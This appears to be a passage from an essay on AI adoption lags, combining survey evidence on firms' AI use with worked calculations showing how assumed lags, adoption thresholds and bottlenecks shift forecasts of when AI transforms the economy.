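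AI researchers have come to forecast a shorter, though still long, gap between capability and full automation. Sarma and colleagues report that, between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. The gap between the two medians therefore fell from 104 years to 69. If question wording inflated the gap equally in both surveys, the fall still suggests that opinion changed, though it isn't evidence about whether the new opinion is right.

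The example also assumes that adopting one system doesn't affect adoption of the other. But a hospital that expects a much better system in year 3 may never start the eight-year project, which would slow adoption of weak AI even further. A hospital that does start will have tidied its records by year 5, which could shorten the strong system's lag.

The self-driving case makes overtaking less plausible. If developers need two years of data from working installations of the weak system, they can't finish the strong one before year 10, and hospitals can't use it before year 12. Overtaking is therefore more plausible for office work, where developers can train AI without many customers, than for driving or medicine.

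### What firms report about today's AI

Current evidence can look contradictory because surveys measure different things. Some count any use, so a firm is an adopter if one person there asked a chatbot for help last week. Others try to measure intensive use, such as the share of working hours or tasks that involve AI. Productivity measures track changes in output or profit.

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys American businesses on whether they use AI at all. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Because the new question caused that jump, joining the two series would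 overstate the growth in adoption.

With the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If adoption were following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take about 12 years at this rate, though rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 9 to 16 years. The middle curve of Korinek and colleagues falls within that range, and their slow curve takes longer. However, their curves describe the share of task instances, which is much harder to raise than the share of firms with at least one user.

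Large companies are moving faster with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. "Scaling" means more than a trial, but a company can expand its use of agents in one department without changing the rest of its work, so the figure measures something between any use and intensive use. It also relies on companies' descriptions of their own progress, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

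In the same survey, the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Slow reorganisation would explain this, as it did in the factories David studied. But companies that only began expanding their use of AI agents this year have had little time to profit from them. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which makes profit a poor measure of output.

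Software offers a more direct comparison. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, so there was little sign that users wanted the extra releases.

An adoption lag can't explain this difference, because these programmers were already using AI. Some of it may come from steps that AI had not sped up as much, such as review, testing and deciding what to build. A stronger system could take over some of those steps, so this part of the delay might shrink as AI improves. More capable programming tools would do less to increase downloads, since people have limited time for new software.

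Together, the figures fit the pattern Comin and Mestieri found across countries, in which first use spreads well ahead of heavy use. They are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of current AI, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could do a whole job.

### What today's data can and cannot test

Aschenbrenner's argument predicts slow adoption of today's AI, so seeing slow adoption now is not evidence against it. In the example, almost nobody would be using AI for hospital billing in year 4, whether his argument is right or every system has an eight-year lag. The two accounts differ only from year 5, when hospitals either start using the strong system or keep waiting.

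This makes the remote-employee argument hard to test, because its supporters can explain any slow adoption by saying that AI isn't yet good enough. It can be tested before AI can do whole jobs only if it also implies something about earlier systems. The natural implication is that lags should shorten with each generation of AI, since each can do a larger part of a job and more of its own integration.

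A fair test of whether delays shrink as AI becomes more capable would compare organisations that are adopting AI for the first time, within the same industry and for the same task. Once a hospital has connected one model to its records, it can often switch to a newer model in days. The newer model's lag then looks very short, but only because the hospital did the slow work when it adopted the earlier one.

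Adoption of new models also looks faster than it is if researchers average the lags of customers who have adopted so far, because six months after a release no customer can have taken longer than six months. It is better to compare generations at the same age. Suppose that, among hospitals new to AI, one generation handles 2 percent of billing work a year after its release, the next 5 percent and the one after that 12 percent. This rise would suggest that lags are shrinking, especially if each installation also took fewer engineering hours. Researchers would still have to account for falling prices and for hospitals learning from one another.

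Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look stronger if the share stayed near 2 percent while AI became much more capable. It would also look stronger if nearly every hospital had some AI users but the share of work done by AI hardly changed from one generation to the next.

Lags may well shrink more for some tasks than for others. They could fall quickly for billing but stay the same for diagnosis, where a regulator has to approve each tool. Davidson also expects competition to limit delays in some strategically important fields. A single average lag would then be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

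The clearest early evidence would come from the first ordinary office job that AI can do in full, as well as a person and at lower cost. If most employers gave that job to AI within a year or two, without first redesigning the work around it, decades of experience with motors and computers would be a poor guide to later AI adoption. If most were still running pilot projects after five years, the remote-employee argument would have failed for the kind of work it fits best.

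## How far lag assumptions move the dates

Until AI can do a whole office job, forecasters have to guess how quickly employers would hand that job over. Modellers have published little about how far this guess moves their forecasts. The table lists the published results that bear on a lag. A test may still exist for entries marked "none found" or "not checked".

| Model | Lag parameter | Range | Published change |
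|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Customers' deployment lag (left out) | None found | None found |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Help from AI in research and the economy | On or off | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks rises from 5.0 to 14.0 years |
| Davidson | Several frictions together | Judged by eye | Takeoff about 30% longer |
| *GATE* | Adjustment time, ordinary capital | 0.5 to 2 years | None found |
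| *GATE* | Adjustment time and cost exponent, chips | 1 to 4 years; 3 to 5 | None found |
| Potlogea and Ho | Immobile workers, research wedge and investor doubt | All on | 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated; no date given |
| OECD | Speed of adoption | Slowest to fastest | Productivity gain of 0.4% to 1.3% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | Adoption in 2030 | 20% to 60% | GDP 1.6% to 32.4% higher, with capability also changing |
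| Acemoglu | Share of exposed tasks automated in ten years | Not checked | Not checked |
| AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model | No lag for customers | Not checked | Not checked |

None of the results in the table shows how much lag assumptions change the date when AI transforms the economy. The OECD comes closest to a direct test, since its range reflects how fast firms adopt AI, but its result is a growth rate.

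Davidson's comparison of takeoff with and without AI's help tests the most extreme lag anyone could assume. In the aggressive version of the main scenario in the *Takeoff speeds report*, leaving out AI's help lengthens takeoff from 0.4 to 0.9 years. With high training requirements, it lengthens takeoff from 15.7 to 63.6 years. The effect varies this much because AI's help multiplies the speed of progress. Davidson's 30 percent correction is also multiplicative, so it would add about three months to a takeoff of 0.8 years and almost four years to one of 12.5 years. A fixed delay, such as a hospital's two-year approval process, lasts just as long whether takeoff is fast or slow.

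*GATE* gives ranges for its adjustment costs, and the equations allow a rough estimate of how much those ranges matter. Consider again the simplified economy in which AI does all the work and output would grow by 30 percent a year if expansion cost nothing extra. If all capital consists of chips of constant quality, the actual growth rate g solves

((1 + ag)^χ − 1)/(χa) = 0.3

where a is the adjustment time and χ the cost exponent. Compared with about 18 percent at the default values, the mildest values in the range, one year and an exponent of 3, give 24 percent, while the most severe, four years and an exponent of 5, give 12 percent. Output would then take about 10 years to grow tenfold in the mild case and 19 in the severe one. The range for ordinary capital matters much less, with growth between 24 and 28 percent.

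These figures apply only after full automation, and better chips would raise them. They don't measure how much slow investment would delay full automation, which would require running the whole model. That test should be easy because the public version of GATE lets users save two runs and compare them side by side.

### The same lag on a fast and a slow path

A simple calculation can isolate the adoption lag by applying one adoption rule to different capability forecasts. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly from 20 percent in year 0 to 100 percent in year T. T is 3 years on the fast path and 12 on the slow path, close to the median and the 90th percentile of takeoff times in Davidson's simulations. Adoption starts at zero and follows the partial adjustment equation from earlier, with a time constant τ of five years.

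While capability is still rising, adoption is

A(t) = 0.2 + b(t − τ) + (bτ − 0.2)e^(−t/τ)

where b = 0.8/T is the yearly rise in capability. After year T the unadopted share shrinks exponentially:

1 − A(t) = (1 − A(T))e^(−(t − T)/τ)

On the fast path, AI can do every task by year 3 but does only 29 percent of them. From year 3, the unadopted share takes 1.8 years to fall from 71 to 50 percent and 9.8 years to fall from 71 to 10 percent. The table gives the year in which each share is reached. In the last two rows, τ falls to one year as soon as AI can do every task.

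| Path and lag | AI can do 50% | AI does 50% | AI can do 90% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, τ = 5 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Slow, τ = 5 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Fast, τ = 5, then 1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Slow, τ = 5, then 1 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 13.2 |

Five years is illustrative, but similar to what some forecasters assume. On the fast path, a τ of 3.5 years reproduces Davidson's rough guess that actual use would take ten years to spread from a fifth of tasks to nearly all. If AI could already do every task, τ values of 2.7, 4.1 and 8.6 years would make adoption rise from 10 to 90 percent in the same time as the three adoption curves of Korinek and colleagues.

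### The threshold matters as much as the lag

With τ at five years, defining transformative impact as AI doing 90 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent moves the forecast date eight to nine years later, even if every other assumption stays the same, including how quickly firms adopt AI. The next table shows how this compares with changing the lag itself.

| τ | Fast path, 50% adoption | Fast path, 90% adoption | Slow path, 50% adoption | Slow path, 90% adoption |
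|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 17.8 |
| 10 years | 8.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 28.6 |

Doubling τ from five to ten years delays 50 percent adoption by a little over three years, but 90 percent adoption by about eleven. Disagreements about lags therefore mostly concern the late stages of adoption. Two forecasters who assume very different values of τ might agree fairly closely on when AI will do half of all work.

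A permanent limit on adoption has an even larger effect at high thresholds. Adding Chen's 80 percent ceiling to the fast path with a τ of five years delays 50 percent adoption from year 4.8 to year 6.2, and adoption never reaches 90 percent.

The dates also depend on the form of the lag. If every task instead waited exactly five years, the fast path would reach 50 percent adoption in year 6.1 and 90 percent in year 7.6. Partial adjustment with the same five-year lag reaches 50 percent more than a year earlier and 90 percent more than five years later. The difference is smaller on the slow path, where the fixed delay gives years 9.5 and 15.5. "A five-year lag" is therefore too vague to produce a date, because it could mean that every hospital waits five years or that some start at once while others take fifteen.

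### A lag that shrinks, or grows

If more capable AI is easier to adopt, the date of 90 percent adoption moves more than the date of 50 percent adoption. Cutting τ to one year once AI can do everything brings 90 percent adoption forward by almost eight years on the fast path and almost five on the slow one. It brings 50 percent adoption forward by only 1.4 years on the fast path and not at all on the slow one, because there AI already does half of all tasks before τ falls.

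Years of slow adoption of early systems make surprisingly little difference to the later dates if firms can adopt the final system quickly. With τ at one year throughout, the fast path reaches 50 percent adoption in year 2.1 and 90 percent in year 4.0, compared with years 3.4 and 5.0 when τ falls in year 3.

A falling τ can also make the impact sudden even after a long delay. On the slow path, capability takes six years to rise from 50 to 90 percent of tasks. Adoption takes 8.6 years to make the same rise if τ stays at five, but only four if τ falls to one. With the falling τ, the impact comes later than the capability but builds faster, a possibility *Takeoff speeds report* describes. On the fast path with a falling τ, adoption takes 1.6 years to go from 50 to 90 percent, about as long as capability does.

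The lag could also grow if people are most reluctant to give AI the last tasks it learns, such as running courts or treating seriously ill patients. If τ rises to ten years on the fast path once AI can do everything, adoption reaches 50 percent in year 6.5 and 90 percent in year 22.6. If τ falls to one year instead, adoption reaches 90 percent in year 5, almost eighteen years earlier, although the two forecasts are identical in capability and in the first three years of adoption.

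### Faster capability makes adoption a larger part of the wait

With τ fixed at five years, about three-quarters of the time to 50 percent adoption on the fast path is spent waiting for firms to adopt AI, compared with about half on the slow path. For 90 percent adoption, the shares are 80 percent on the fast path and 41 percent on the slow path. The shares are lower on the slow path because capability rises slowly enough for firms to adopt AI for the early tasks while developers are still working on the later ones.

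A lag of the same length therefore matters more to someone who expects a fast takeoff. If takeoff takes 12 years instead of the 3 they expected, 90 percent capability comes almost eight years later than they forecast, but 90 percent adoption comes only five years later. A forecaster who expected a τ of five years when it was actually ten would be wrong about the same adoption date by more than eleven years.

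These years count from the point when AI can do 20 percent of tasks, so uncertainty about when that happens adds to the uncertainty in the dates. Davidson's simulations put the 20th and 80th percentiles for full automation at 2032.7 and 2070.3, a range of nearly 38 years. A ten-year delay to 90 percent adoption is modest compared with that range. When the simulations assume lower training requirements, the percentiles are 2028.6 and 2044.1, and the same ten years equal almost two-thirds of the range. The simulations date from 2023, but they illustrate why adoption deserves more attention from people who are fairly sure that capable AI will come soon.

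The lag also changes how fast the economy automates, and therefore how fast it grows. On the fast path, capability rises by 27 percentage points a year, while adoption rises by at most 14. On the slow path, the two rise at almost the same speed, capability by 6.7 points a year and adoption by up to 6.4. Leaving out the lag therefore makes growth forecasts much too high for a fast takeoff but distorts peak growth much less for a slow one.

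### When capability grows exponentially

The straight-line paths begin when AI can already do a fifth of all tasks. Before that, the share may grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. Let it grow exponentially at rate g, so that

f(t) = f₀e^(gt)

After a short initial period, partial adjustment makes adoption grow at the same rate, as a constant fraction of capability:

A(t) = f(t)/(1 + gτ)

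To check this, write A as cf, where c is the constant fraction. The adjustment equation becomes cg = (1 − c)/τ, and solving for c gives 1/(1 + gτ). Adoption reaches any given level when capability has grown beyond it by a factor of 1 + gτ, so the delay between the two dates is

ln(1 + gτ)/g

| Growth of capability | Delay, τ = 5 | Delay, τ = 10 | Share of AI's potential in use, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
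| g = 0.1 | 4.1 years | 6.9 years | 67% |
| Doubling every year (g = 0.69) | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

When growth is very slow, the delay approaches τ. Faster growth shortens the delay but leaves more of what AI can do unused. If capability doubles every year, AI can already do about 9 percent of tasks by the time people use it for 2 percent. A survey of adoption would then badly understate capability, even though use lags by only about two years.

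Fast growth also makes the date less sensitive to the lag. Doubling τ from five to ten years adds almost three years to the delay when g is 0.1, but less than one year when capability doubles annually. Adoption closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year, so a rapidly growing gap soon produces a lot of adoption.

The formula holds only while the share of work AI can do is well below 100 percent. A share that doubles every year from 10 percent reaches 80 percent after three years and cannot double again. As the share levels off, adoption continues to catch up, but the last part takes a long time. A forecaster who measured a two-year delay during the exponential phase and added it to the date of 90 percent capability would get year 4.8 on the fast path, but the right answer would be year 12.8 if τ stayed at five years. Short delays early on are therefore poor evidence that AI will take over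 most work quickly.

### What the calculation leaves out

All these numbers are illustrative. The calculation doesn't model bottlenecks, so it gives the share of tasks that AI does, not the resulting output. It also assumes that capability follows a fixed path, no matter how little people use AI.

Bottlenecks raise the share of tasks AI has to do before output reaches a given level. Suppose transformative impact means a tenfold rise in output. By the simple formula for the maximum gain in output, AI would then have to do 54 percent of tasks with Davidson's ρ of −0.5, and 68 percent with a ρ of −1, as in the model of Korinek and colleagues. The share would be 90 percent if extra work on one task could not make up at all for a shortage of another.

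| Bottleneck | Share AI must do | Year reached with no lag | Year reached with τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5 | 54% | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| ρ = −1 | 68% | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| No substitution | 90% | 2.6 | 12.8 |

These dates are for the fast path. Going from the weakest bottleneck to the strongest delays tenfold output by less than a year and a half without an adoption lag, and by almost eight years with the lag. Bottlenecks and lags therefore increase each other's effects, and bottlenecks will hardly affect the date in a model that assumes instant adoption. Slow construction of chips and equipment would delay output further, since the formula assumes that AI becomes plentiful on a task as soon as firms adopt it.

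If slow adoption also slowed capability progress, the dates would be later still. In a severe case, capability's rise would stretch from 3 years to 12, the same nine-year difference as between Davidson's main runs with and without AI's help. With τ at five years, this would move 50 percent adoption from year 4.8 to year 9.2, and 90 percent from year 12.8 to year 17.8. The effect would be much smaller if AI companies kept using their own systems and investors kept paying for chips. The feedback would add most to the delay if τ were short at the end, because firms would then have little backlog to clear while they waited for better AI. With τ falling to one year, the longer rise would move 90 percent adoption by more than eight years, from year 5.0 to year 13.2.

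Some other simplifications matter less. If AI already did 10 percent of tasks in year 0, both adoption dates on the fast path would come about five months earlier. If capability rose slowly at first and then accelerated, as it does in the *Takeoff speeds report*, adoption would come later, by about five months for a rise proportional to the square of time.
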